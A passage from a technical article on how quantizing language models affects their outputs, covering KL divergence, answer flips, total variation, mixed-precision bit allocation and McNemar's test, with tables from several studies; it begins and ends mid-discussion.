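Among the plain builds, each extra GB lowers the divergence by 0.013 nats between 4 and 6 bits and by 0.002 nats between 6 and 8 bits. An extra GB has less effect here than for Llama 3 8B because it is spread across more than three times as many weights.

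The 8-bit mean of 0.0139 nats is ten times Llama 3 8B's, but the median is very low. The 95th percentile is 0.0045 nats and the 99th is 0.030, so at least 60% of the mean comes from 1% of the positions. One position diverges by more than 21 nats. Eight-bit rounding alone seems unlikely to cause a divergence that large, and a difference in the software may be partly responsible. The 4-bit build's mean is only eight times the 8-bit build's, while its median is about 35 times as high.

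### Builds of the same size can differ by a factor of two

Divergence depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits per weight. For Llama 3 8B, Q4_0 takes 4.34 GiB and diverges by 0.072 nats. Q4_K_S takes 4.37 GiB and diverges by 0.043 nats, or by 0.032 with an importance matrix, which is almost as accurate as Q4_K_M without one. By the factor-of-four rule, going from 0.072 to 0.032 is equivalent to adding more than half a bit per weight. Q4_1 compares even less favorably, since at 4.78 GiB it is larger than Q4_K_M and has more than twice the divergence. The importance matrix helps most at low bit widths, reducing KL by 10% for Q4_K_M and by 25% for Q2_K.

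Newer formats continue to improve on older ones. *Shifter Quantization* (Huang, 2026) stores a few extra bits for each group of four or eight weights. The program either appends these bits to the codes or uses them to shift the codes before multiplying. KL on WikiText-2 was 24% to 40% lower than for existing 4-bit builds from NInfer, another program for running models locally, and 6.6% to 7.8% lower than for the 2-bit format Q2_K. By the same rule, the 4-bit gain is equivalent to 0.2 to 0.4 bits per weight and the 2-bit gain to about 0.05. These conversions assume equal file sizes, but files with the same label, such as "4-bit", can differ in size.

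Mixed precision can also give worse results. The build of Qwen3.6-27B labelled 4-bit in the table stores about every fourth attention layer at 8 bits. It is 3.4 GB larger than the plain 6-bit build and diverges twice as much.

### The 120-run comparison of Q4_K and Q4_0

Qamar and colleagues tested whether the advantage of Q4_K over Q4_0 holds across models and tasks. They ran five models of roughly 1 to 8 billion weights on four benchmarks, in BF16 and five quantized formats (Q8_0, Q6_K, Q4_K, Q4_0 and Q2_K). They conclude that Q4_K "generally" diverges less than Q4_0 at similar memory, but in their tables Q4_K has the lower total variation in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Q4_0's total variation is 1.4 to 4.1 times as large, and Q4_K uses at most half a GB more memory.

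Their most striking case is Teuken-7B, a model built for European languages, on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Under Q4_0, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 89 of the 1,838 answers (4.84%) flipped, nearly half of them from wrong to right. The total variation distance was 0.560 under Q4_0 and 0.136 under Q4_K, where 3.43% of the answers flipped.

A distance of 0.560 is unusually large for a 4-bit build. By Pinsker's inequality, it implies a mean KL of at least 0.63 nats, nearly nine times what llama.cpp measured for Q4_0 on Llama 3 8B. The distance is also almost as large as Teuken's under Q2_K, 0.583, whereas Llama 3's Q2_K build diverges six times as much as its Q4_0 build on WikiText-2.

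The method probably explains much of this. Qamar and colleagues compared the two distributions at one position per prompt, the token that follows the prompt. Their prompts use a fixed template that ends in a cue such as "Answer:", after which a model might reasonably continue with a space, a line break or the first word of an answer. If rounding happens to favour line breaks there, the same shift recurs in every prompt, so averaging over 1,838 questions does not remove it.

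Two patterns in the tables fit this explanation. Teuken's distance under Q4_0 is about the same on all four benchmarks, between 0.510 and 0.560, although the questions have little in common. For two of the five models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, the Q4_K build is slightly closer to the original than the Q6_K build on every benchmark, whereas the 6-bit build should be clearly closer when measured over many varied positions.

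Accuracy was almost unaffected because it came from a different calculation. Qamar and colleagues scored each complete answer option by its average log-probability per token, so shifts in probability among tokens that begin none of the options need not change which option scores highest. Answers can also change when the distance is small. On CausalBench, a test of causal reasoning, Mistral-7B under Q4_0 had a distance of only 0.030, yet 78% of its answers flipped. Gemma-2B under Q2_K had a distance of 0.270 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but none of its answers flipped because it answered "true" to every question at every precision level. Measuring the distance at several positions, including those inside the answers, would show how much of Teuken's 0.560 comes from the template.

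### How many bits a target requires

Most quantization methods start from a size and try to make the build as accurate as possible. SLQ, a method from Helcig and colleagues, instead searches for the smallest build that meets one of two quality targets. A "task-lossless" build keeps at least 99% of the original's average benchmark score. A "distribution-lossless" build has an expected acceptance rate that meets a threshold of 0.985 to 0.99, depending on the model.

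| Model | Bits per weight, task-lossless | Bits per weight, distribution-lossless |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 3.59 | 6.55 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.73 | 5.75 |

Preserving the original model's output distribution takes one to three more bits than preserving its benchmark scores. The 5.70-bit build of Qwen3-8B chose the same token as the original at 98.1% of 6,531 positions in replies that the original wrote with greedy decoding. Yet its average benchmark score was 99.3% of the original's, while the 4.72-bit build's was 100.3%. The difference is presumably due to sampling noise, which is why Helcig and colleagues do not use benchmark scores to find distribution-lossless builds.

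According to a footnote, the 3.30-bit average for Qwen3.5-27B covers only some of its layers. The rest stay in BF16, so the whole file averages more than 3.3 bits per weight. The next lowest figure is 3.59 bits.

### Assigning bits to layers

SLQ finds these builds in four steps:

1. It starts with every group of layers at 8 bits and switches them to a lower width one at a time, in random order, recording how much KL and the acceptance rate change at each switch.
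2. It repeats this with other random orders and averages the changes for each group. This average, called a Shapley value, estimates what the lower width costs in that group, given that other groups may already have been reduced. SLQ does this separately for every width from 2 to 7 bits.
3. Given a limit on the average number of bits, an optimization program chooses one width for each group so that the estimated costs add up to as little as possible.
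4. SLQ raises or lowers the limit until it finds the smallest one that meets the target.

Suppose reducing either of two layers from 6 bits to 4 would save the same memory. If the reduction adds 0.002 nats of KL divergence in the first layer and 0.010 in the second, the program reduces the first. In the 5.70-bit build of Qwen3-8B, the attention key and value tensors mostly get 8 bits and the feed-forward tensors 4 or 5. Q4_K_M's hand-written recipe also gives extra bits to the value tensors, but it does the same for some of the feed-forward tensors.

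For the task-lossless target, SLQ first has to convert a loss in benchmark score into a KL limit. It measures the score loss and the KL divergence of one build and assumes that the two are proportional. If a 4-bit build diverges by 0.03 nats and loses 2.4% of the score, a 1% loss corresponds to 0.0125 nats. Helcig and colleagues advise against using a 3-bit build for this step because the relationship is no longer linear at that level.

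On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SLQ reached a KL of 0.004 nats at 5.59 bits per weight. Helcig and colleagues compare this with 0.017 nats for a 4-bit QTIP build, but the extra 1.6 bits alone should reduce KL about ninefold. Their own uniform builds are a fairer comparison. If layers contribute independently, a random mixture of 5-bit and 6-bit layers averaging 5.59 bits would have a KL of about 0.0046 nats, so choosing each layer's width carefully lowers KL by roughly 15%. Having more widths to choose from matters more. SLQ needed 7.74 bits per weight to reach 0.0020 nats when it could use only 4 and 8 bits, but it reached 0.0018 nats at 6.19 bits when it could also use all the widths in between.

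The estimates take about 15 hours on one professional graphics card for an 8-billion-weight model, and Helcig and colleagues consider the computation prohibitive above 100 billion weights. A faster method, which assumes that the layers do not affect one another, produces slightly larger builds for the same target.

### When the measure is also the objective

Helcig and colleagues report KL on the calibration set that guided SLQ's search, and a search that minimizes KL on some text favors builds that do well on that text. They evaluated QTIP on the same positions, although its developers had not tuned it to them, so SLQ has an advantage of unknown size. The advantage is probably small, because the search chooses only one width per group of layers, and repeated runs with different calibration samples gave acceptance rates within 0.0005 of each other. But that agreement does not show how the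 build behaves on a kind of text that none of the samples contained.

The more serious risk is that the search will remove bits where the measure doesn't detect the damage. SLQ counts only the original's ten most likely tokens and averages over all positions. Compressing a layer that matters mainly for an uncommon language, or for a decision that comes up once in a thousand prompts, will therefore barely raise the measured divergence. A low mean KL is some evidence that the model still handles such cases if it was quantized by ordinary rounding, which doesn't favor the tested text, but it is weaker evidence if the search optimized for that value.

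Numerical errors can also distort the search results. Yang and colleagues ranked a model's layers by the KL that quantizing each one caused, and used the ranking to decide which to quantize. When they used one 16-bit calculation of KL, four of the eight layers selected were wrong, and the resulting model had a 9.8% higher true KL on separate text. Its perplexity hardly differed, so checking perplexity would not have exposed the mistake. In general, the right safeguard is to test the model on separate text, preferably of a different kind from the calibration samples and scored with a measure that the search did not use.

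### Model size and architecture

Larger models are reputed to tolerate quantization better, and benchmark scores support this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares GGUF builds with their BF16 originals on seven benchmarks. The 32-billion-weight model matched or exceeded its original's average at every level tested, down to Q4_K_M. At Q4_K_M, the 7-billion model lost 2.1 points, the 3.7-billion model 6.9 and the 0.9-billion model 5.3. The two smallest models had already lost 0.9 to 3.3 points at levels from Q8_0 to Q5_0.

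Divergence does not fall so clearly as models get larger. Among Helcig and colleagues' models, Qwen3-32B needs 0.7 fewer bits than Qwen3-8B for a near-identical distribution, but Llama-3.3-70B needs more bits than any of the others. In the 120-run study, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B had similar distances on MMLU under Q4_K, at 0.055 and 0.066. A given divergence does seem to lower benchmark scores less in larger models. The 4-bit QTIP build of Llama-3.3-70B diverges more than that of Llama-3.1-8B, yet it keeps 99.9% of its original's benchmark score, while the smaller model keeps only 97.9%.

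Dense and mixture-of-experts models also differ less than one might expect. A dense model uses all its weights for every token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, but all of them still have to fit in memory. Helcig and colleagues applied SLQ to it without changes and needed about half a bit more per weight than for the dense Qwen3.5-27B, for both targets. The 27-billion model's averages leave out its BF16 layers, so this small difference is uncertain. Nikolić and colleagues collected builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ranging from 2.17 to 6.14 bits per weight. One at 3.93 bits has a KL of 0.069 nats on WikiText-2, compared with 0.084 for the 4.0-bit Q3_K_M build of Llama 3 8B, a dense model, with an importance matrix.

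A mixture-of-experts model gives the quantizer more choice in how to allocate bits. Its router, which picks the experts for each token, and its shared experts, which process every token, hold few of the weights but affect all the output, so storing them at 8 bits takes little extra memory. Three MLX builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at roughly 4 bits are 20.4, 20.7 and 21.1 GB, and diverge by 0.074, 0.027 and 0.040 nats respectively, measured against an 8-bit build instead of the BF16 original. Router precision cannot fully explain these differences, because the best and worst builds both keep their routers at 8 bits, while the second best keeps them at 4.

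### A larger model at 4 bits or a smaller one at 8

Q4_K_M uses about 4.9 bits per weight and Q8_0 about 8.5, so the same memory can hold a model with 1.7 times as many weights in Q4_K_M. For example, a 14-billion-weight model in Q4_K_M and an 8-billion-weight model in Q8_0 both need about 8.5 GB. The Q8_0 build will nearly always have the lower KL, but the KL values can't be used to choose between the two builds because each is measured against a different original, and the smaller original may be the worse model.

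Comparing the two candidates directly does not solve the problem either, because KL divergence between their next-token distributions measures how much they disagree, not which of them is right. If their vocabularies differ, it is undefined without some way of matching tokens.

Qamar and colleagues' tables contain two pairs that need similar amounts of memory. Total variation, like the memory figures, comes from PIQA.

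| Build | Memory, GB | Total variation from its own original | PIQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Gemma-2B, Q4_K | 2.4 | 0.083 | 74.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q8_0 | 1.9 | 0.013 | 73.0% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q2_K | 3.6 | 0.257 | 74.6% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-2B, Q8_0 | 3.4 | 0.052 | 75.5% | 29.2% |

In the first pair, the larger model at 4 bits is six times as far from its original as the smaller model is from its own, yet it scores slightly higher on both tests. It also uses half a GB more memory. In the second pair, the larger model at Q2_K is five times as far from its original, and it scores lower on PIQA but higher on MMLU. The MMLU scores are weak evidence because they are all close to the 25% expected from guessing.

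Helcig and colleagues' results are clearer for one model family, Qwen3. Qwen3-32B at 3.59 bits takes up slightly less memory than Qwen3-8B at 16 bits, but it scores 86.0% on MMLU against 71.2% for the smaller model, and 68.9% against 63.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. An 8-bit build of Qwen3-8B would halve that model's memory, but it is very unlikely to close the nearly 15-point gap on MMLU, because it only approximates the 16-bit model.

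## How small probability shifts change answers

Dutta and colleagues introduced flips in 2024 to count the answers that change when a model is compressed. Their main comparison covers five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion weights, on seven benchmarks. They tested six quantization schemes, three at 8 bits (bitsandbytes, GPTQ and SmoothQuant) and three at 4 bits (bitsandbytes, GPTQ and AWQ). By their summary, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit original under all six, and usually within 1. Yet up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ kept flips to about 1%. (The summary is too generous to SmoothQuant. An early version of the paper lists two Yi models that changed 29% and 36% of their right answers on MMLU under it, and accuracy can hardly have survived that.)

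The count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would add 43% to the flips on MMLU. Answers flip more often on harder tasks. Under the bitsandbytes schemes, flip rates were 10% to 25% on GSM8K, where the model has to write out several steps of arithmetic, and 2% to 4% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Larger models flip fewer answers, but Llama 2 70B still flipped 5.6% of its MMLU answers under 4-bit bitsandbytes.

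Dutta and colleagues found that flips and KL divergence rank compressed models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU. They measured KL divergence on MMLU's answer options, and their models ranged from nearly exact 8-bit copies to rough 4-bit ones. The correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that KL divergence measured on Wikipedia text can rank two similar 4-bit models by their flips.

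### Why gains and losses nearly balance

Compression turns nearly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. This is unexpected because most models have more right answers to lose, and a wrong answer on a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right if it changes at random. Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance by the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Small margins are easy to reverse, and models have smaller margins when they are wrong. The figures below are for MMLU, with changes measured under 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization.

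| Model | Average top margin, right answers | Average top margin, wrong answers | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi 6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi 34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and its copy changes answers at the rates of Llama 2 70B. The copy loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If a third of those 53 became right, it would gain 18 and score 1.2 percentage points lower than the original. Dutta and colleagues put the odds "slightly higher" than a third, but the odds calculated from their counts are much better. If gains equal losses, and changes from one wrong answer to another add 43% to the total of gains and losses,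 then about 54% of the changed wrong answers became right. The copy would then gain 28 or 29 right answers, almost canceling the loss of 30. This is probably because a model's second choice is often correct when the model is narrowly wrong.

Answers can flip in both directions without the copy having learned anything. When Dutta and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama3-8B, its accuracy on GSM8K went from 49.39% to 48.97%, while 8.23% of its answers flipped. These figures imply that about 4.3% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.9% from wrong to right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, stronger noise flipped 6.05% of the answers and raised accuracy from 53.24% to 53.49%.

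### Flips as the effect of random noise

The noise test suggests a simple theory. Let $m$ be the difference between the original's scores for two options, and suppose that quantization adds a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The choice flips when the error is larger than the difference and has the opposite sign:

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

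Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer flips half the time when there is an exact tie, 16% of the time when the difference is $\sigma$, and 2.3% of the time when it is $2\sigma$.

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score replies so that a program can pick the better one. At least 89% of the flips occurred where the original's scores differed by less than $2\sigma$. Small models have more of these close calls. Under NF4, a 4-bit format, close calls made up 24.9% of decisions for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and its flip rate was 6.8%. For a related model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 7.0% and 1.2%.

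*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found similar behavior in two diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Among near-ties, where the margin was below 0.1, 47% of choices flipped in one model and 51% in the other. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score.

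Felicio extends the argument from single decisions to the share of next tokens that change. Let $g$ be the difference between the two highest logits at a position, and $\Delta$ the change that quantization makes to it. The first choice flips if $\Delta < -g$. Let $\rho$ be the density of positions near $g = 0$, that is, the share of positions per nat of difference. If $\Delta$ is symmetric around zero, does not depend on $g$, and is small enough that $\rho$ is roughly constant over its range, then

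$$\text{flip rate} \approx \int_0^\infty \rho\,P(\Delta < -g)\,dg = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|$$

For example, if the difference is below 0.1 nats at 1% of positions, $\rho$ is 0.1 per nat, and an average change of 0.3 nats flips the first choice at 1.5% of positions.

The flip rate, the share of positions where the model's first choice of token changes, grows in proportion to the logit errors. KL grows with the square of those errors, so the flip rate grows with the square root of KL, and halving KL removes only about 30% of the flips. llama.cpp's results for Llama 3 8B fit this rule well at low precision. From Q4_K_M to Q2_K, KL rises by a factor of 14, whose square root is 3.8, and the flip rate rises by a factor of 3.6, from 8.1% to 28.9%. The 8-bit build has more flips than the rule predicts, possibly in part because of exact ties. Felicio found that 16-bit logits are so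 coarse that the top two tokens tie exactly at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions, and that these ties account for most flips when the errors are tiny.

Each bit removed doubles the rounding errors, so it should also double the flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small classification model can be compressed, provides data to check this. Of 1,494 decisions, 1.54% changed at 6 bits, 2.88% at 5 bits and 5.49% at 4 bits.

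The ratio of the flip rate to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ depends on the model and text. It ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across Felicio's 54 combinations, so a mean KL of 0.01 nats could mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of first choices changed. Total variation predicts the flip rate far more consistently. In 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models, the flip rate divided by mean total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the values lay between 0.89 and 1.29. A mean total variation of 0.05 therefore usually means that about 5% of first choices changed. Felicio also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more flips had the lower KL in 11% of pairs and the lower total variation in 1%.

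The noise theory also helps to explain why accuracy is so insensitive. Take a choice between two options, and count $m$ as positive when the right one leads. Losses come from decisions just above zero and gains from decisions just below it. If the density of decisions near zero is $\rho_0 + \rho_1 m$, the formula for $P(\text{flip})$ gives

$$\text{flips} \approx 0.8\,\rho_0\,\sigma, \qquad \text{losses} - \text{gains} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho_1\,\sigma^2$$

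Gains and losses in accuracy cancel to first order, because the original model is narrowly right about as often as it is narrowly wrong. Halving the quantization errors would halve the number of changed answers, or flips, but cut the accuracy loss to a quarter, so a model with small errors can change many answers and lose almost no accuracy overall. Shewale and colleagues' results for a reward model with 1.7 billion weights are close to this pattern. Replacing NF4 with plain 4-bit rounding increased flips from 3.58% to 6.20%, a factor of 1.7, and the accuracy loss from 0.97 to 3.32 points, a factor of 3.4, which is close to the square of 1.7 (about 3).

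### Where the noise picture fails

Rounding errors are the same every time a build runs, not random, so repeating a question under greedy decoding does not average them out. Errors from different methods are also related. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that various 3-bit and 4-bit methods do badly on the same inputs, with an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors. Dutta and colleagues had already seen several schemes change the answers to the same questions, but small margins alone could explain that. The correlation between the errors themselves suggests that $\sigma$ is larger for some inputs than for others.

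Quantization may also shrink margins systematically. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) reports that a 4-bit model had a smaller average margin than its original on the same text. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention arithmetic, shows the same effect on questions the model still answered correctly.

Shrinking every margin by the same factor changes no answers, because the leading option still leads. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, deleting six layers from the classifier flattened its scores so much that they had to be multiplied by about four to correct its probabilities, yet only 11 of the 1,494 decisions changed. If quantization multiplied every margin by 0.9, the only effect would be to make the remaining noise matter more, as if $\sigma$ had grown by 11%. This may be why Shewale and colleagues found that margins shrink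 but that accounting for the shrinkage did not improve their predictions of which decisions flip. A constant shift towards one option, however, can flip close decisions without any noise, always towards that option.

The normal distribution also doesn't accurately predict the exact number of flips. In all 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer, the formula predicted too many, typically by 20% to 45%. For ordinary chat models acting as judges, it sometimes predicted too few. A 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model under plain 4-bit rounding changed 37.6% of its verdicts, while the formula predicted 23.6%, because the model reversed choices at margins of 3 to 5 times $\sigma$, where the formula predicts almost no flips.

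The theory fails completely at very low precision. In Felicio's tests, 94% to 100% of the first choices changed with 2-bit weights. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, 2026) also reports abrupt changes at low bit widths rather than a smooth decline.

Felicio compared milder quantization and pruning with Gaussian noise added to the weights. At the same divergence, both methods changed the gap between the top two tokens almost as much as the noise did, and they narrowed it about as often as they widened it. Random noise is therefore a good model of how many top tokens change, though it leaves out much of what determines which ones change.

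The replacement answers also follow a pattern. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found that quantized language models that call software tools mostly repeated mistakes the originals already made. The patterns of failures before and after quantization had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% of failures were new. This would be expected if a flipped choice usually goes to the runner-up. At full precision, Gemma-4 had invented nonexistent tools 649 times, while Qwen-3.6 had broken the tool rules only 9 times. Quantization greatly increased Gemma-4's tendency to invent tools.

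### From one token to a whole reply

Suppose a user asks for an Italian city to visit, and the original model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.41 and "Florence" 0.40. A quantized model that reverses the two will write about Florence, even if rounding hardly affects any later prediction. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* describes a real case in which the 16-bit and 4-bit models had nearly the same probabilities for most tokens, but the top two tokens were almost tied at a few positions. Where rounding reversed their order, the rest of the sentence changed and became less natural.

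Small disagreements add up quickly. If a build agrees with the original's first choice at 98% of positions, and the positions are independent, the chance that it reproduces 100 tokens exactly under greedy decoding is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

Both models continue the same text until their first difference, so agreement measured on the original's own greedy replies is the right starting point. But the same average agreement can produce very different numbers of changed replies, because positions are not independent or equally likely to change. Suppose every 100-token reply has 96 certain tokens and four exact ties, at which the models agree half the time. Average agreement is 98%, but the chance of an identical reply is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If instead half of all replies contain no close choices and the other half have 96% agreement at each token, average agreement is still 98%, but about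 51% of replies match in full.

*Divergent Token Metrics* (Deiseroth and colleagues) proposes two direct measures of how compression changes a model's token choices. The first is the position at which the compressed model's greedy output first differs from the original's. The second is the share of positions in the original's own text where the two models' most likely tokens differ. If the models agree at 98% of positions and positions are independent, the first difference would come at the 50th token on average. After that, the models are continuing different texts, so comparing them position by position means little.

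A different text can still contain the same answer. Shewale and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. The 4-bit versions picked a different solution than the originals for 14.6% to 65.7% of the problems, depending on the model and quantizer, but the final answer changed for only 2.6% to 9.6%. Some token changes matter more than others. *Precision on Demand* (2026) points out that numbers and operators determine the arithmetic in a worked solution, so an error in one of them changes the answer directly.

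Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench to see whether compression also makes free-form replies worse. These are GPT-4's average grades, out of ten.

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Yi 6B | Yi 34B |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 16-bit original | 6.375 | 6.515 | 7.431 | 6.187 | 7.387 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 6.375 | 6.540 | 7.059 | 5.937 | 7.220 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 6.384 | 6.515 | 7.225 | 6.087 | 7.337 |
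| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 6.377 | 6.862 | 7.003 | – | – |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6.018 | 6.459 | 6.801 | 5.751 | 7.156 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 6.015 | 6.443 | 6.937 | 6.096 | 7.053 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 6.317 | 6.806 | 7.018 | 5.840 | 7.185 |

Of the 28 compressed copies, 21 score lower than their original, two score the same and five score higher. Copies with more flips on MMLU tend to do worse on MT-Bench (a rank correlation of −0.75), while MMLU accuracy is less strongly correlated with MT-Bench results (0.36). Llama 2 13B is an exception to the trend. Among the copies whose changes are listed, its SmoothQuant and 4-bit bitsandbytes copies changed the most MMLU answers, yet they received the model's two highest grades.

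Differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to interpret. The 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 2 70B lost 0.2 points, although that scheme caused hardly any flips on the benchmarks. All six copies of the 70B model share one baseline score, so if GPT-4 happened to grade the original generously, they would all look worse.

Dutta and colleagues also read the 70B model's replies themselves. When asked for books published after 1980, the 4-bit copy included some from 1954. It also ignored an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence. The researchers chose ten such examples from 30 questions with similar problems, and they concede that this evaluation is subjective. The examples show what kinds of errors can occur but don't establish how often they occur.

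### Telling a real loss from balanced flips

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, determines whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. It needs both models' results on the same questions. Let $b$ be the number that only the original gets right and $c$ the number that only the build gets right. Questions on which the two agree cancel out of the difference in accuracy, so the test ignores them:

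$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose that, on 400 prompts, 30 answers go from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, and the statistic is $16^2/44 = 5.8$. If each of the 44 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2.3% of the time (exact two-sided binomial test), so this is fairly good evidence of a real loss. A split of 22 to 22 would have the same flip rate, 11%, but a statistic of zero.

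Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the original's accuracy were 80% and the quantized model's 76%, a test that treated these as results from two separate sets of 400 prompts would give a p-value of about 0.17. The method works for any label with two values, including whether a model refuses a request.

Shewale and colleagues found 60 losses and 59 gains for one reward model with a billion weights under NF4, so the test shows no sign of a decline even though 4% of the decisions changed. But losses outnumber gains in all 24 combinations of six models and four quantizers that they list, sometimes by more than three to one. These models start with accuracies of 88% to 95%, so they have few wrong answers to correct.

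In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided version of the test, which detects only losses, to optimized Llama and Mistral models. They used six benchmarks with about 25,000 questions in total, or 20,000 for the 70B model. The table shows some of their results. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format.

| Model and change | Flips | Accuracy lost, points | p-value, all benchmarks pooled |
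| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same setup run again | 1.31% | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, different graphics cards | 2.73% | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FP8 model | 8.71% | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FP8 attention and stored context | 9.03% | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 12.63% | 1.73 | below 0.00001 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 4.18% | 0.61 | 0.00001 |
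| Llama-3.3-70B, FP8 attention and stored context | 4.18% | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The two 70B variants have the same flip rate, but one loses twice as much accuracy as the other. Among the 8B variants, an FP8 model with no measurable loss flips almost as many answers as one with a clear loss. A p-value doesn't identify the cause of a loss. A 4-bit copy of the 70B model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. Kübler and colleagues attributed the drop to an apparent bug in vLLM, the program running the model, because it was much less severe in other software.

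Kübler and colleagues criticize Dutta and colleagues for treating flips as a sign of degradation. Even without compression, 1.3% to 2.8% of answers flip when the software or hardware changes, because 16-bit arithmetic gives slightly different results when a program adds numbers in a different order. They also argue that a 2-point drop in accuracy is not negligible if the test is large enough. Both objections are sound for judging whether a model got worse, but they are less relevant to someone who needs a faithful copy. A build that gains 50 correct answers and loses 50 others passes McNemar's test perfectly, even though 100 answers changed. The flip rate from changing software or hardware is a useful baseline, and the FP8 model's rate of 8.7% is still at least three times as high.

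Passing the test does not prove that accuracy is unchanged, either. The FP8 model's result has a standard error of 0.19 points, so it is compatible with a true loss of a quarter of a point.

Because only flipped answers count, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original 8B model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro and removed the questions whose result never varied, nearly half of the total. The remaining questions contained 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by FP8 attention. Dropping the stable questions saves almost half the testing time but misses the other flips.

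## What divergence says about task performance

Running a full set of benchmarks on every published build of a model takes a lot of compute, so people often choose a build by its KL divergence instead. This makes sense only if builds with lower divergence also do better on tasks. They do when the differences in divergence are large. The differences between good 4-bit builds are small, and there is only weak evidence that the build with lower divergence does better.

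### Accuracy as noise increases

The strongest evidence that KL predicts task performance comes from an experiment by Helcig and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights of six models. They scaled the noise to the spread of each weight matrix, to imitate rounding errors. They increased it step by step, each time measuring KL and accuracy on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code, and retrieval of facts from a long text. Every model kept its original accuracy as long as KL stayed below 0.01 nats. Beyond that, accuracy at first fell roughly linearly. Under heavier noise, the decline depended on the task, with mathematics and code the most sensitive and retrieval the least. Larger models tolerated more divergence.

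The theory of random errors predicts that accuracy loss rises in a straight line with KL, because both grow with the square of the errors while the errors are small. A line through zero also implies a slight loss at KL below 0.01 nats, but that loss would usually be too small to distinguish from the variation of about 1% between repeated runs of the same model.

The share of the score lost per unit of divergence varies widely between models. For each 0.01 nats of divergence, the 4-bit QTIP build of Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.2% of the original model's score and the 3-bit build lost 0.8%, while the 4-bit QTIP build of Llama-3.3-70B lost only 0.04%. Another 4-bit build of the 70B model, made with YAQA, diverged less than the QTIP build (0.0150 nats against 0.0244) but lost slightly more of the score in total (0.5% against 0.1%). These two losses are too close to show that either build is better, but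 they don't support choosing a build by its KL divergence.

Because of this variation, SLQ sets a separate KL limit for each model, based on the benchmark results of one build. A single benchmark can dominate those results. The uniform 4-bit build of Qwen3-8B that Helcig and colleagues tested lost 2.4% on average over seven scores, but about four-fifths of the loss came from MMLU, where accuracy fell from 71.2% to 60.0%. On GSM8K, the build scored higher than the original. A KL limit derived from this build would mostly reflect the model's performance on MMLU.

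### Ranking published builds

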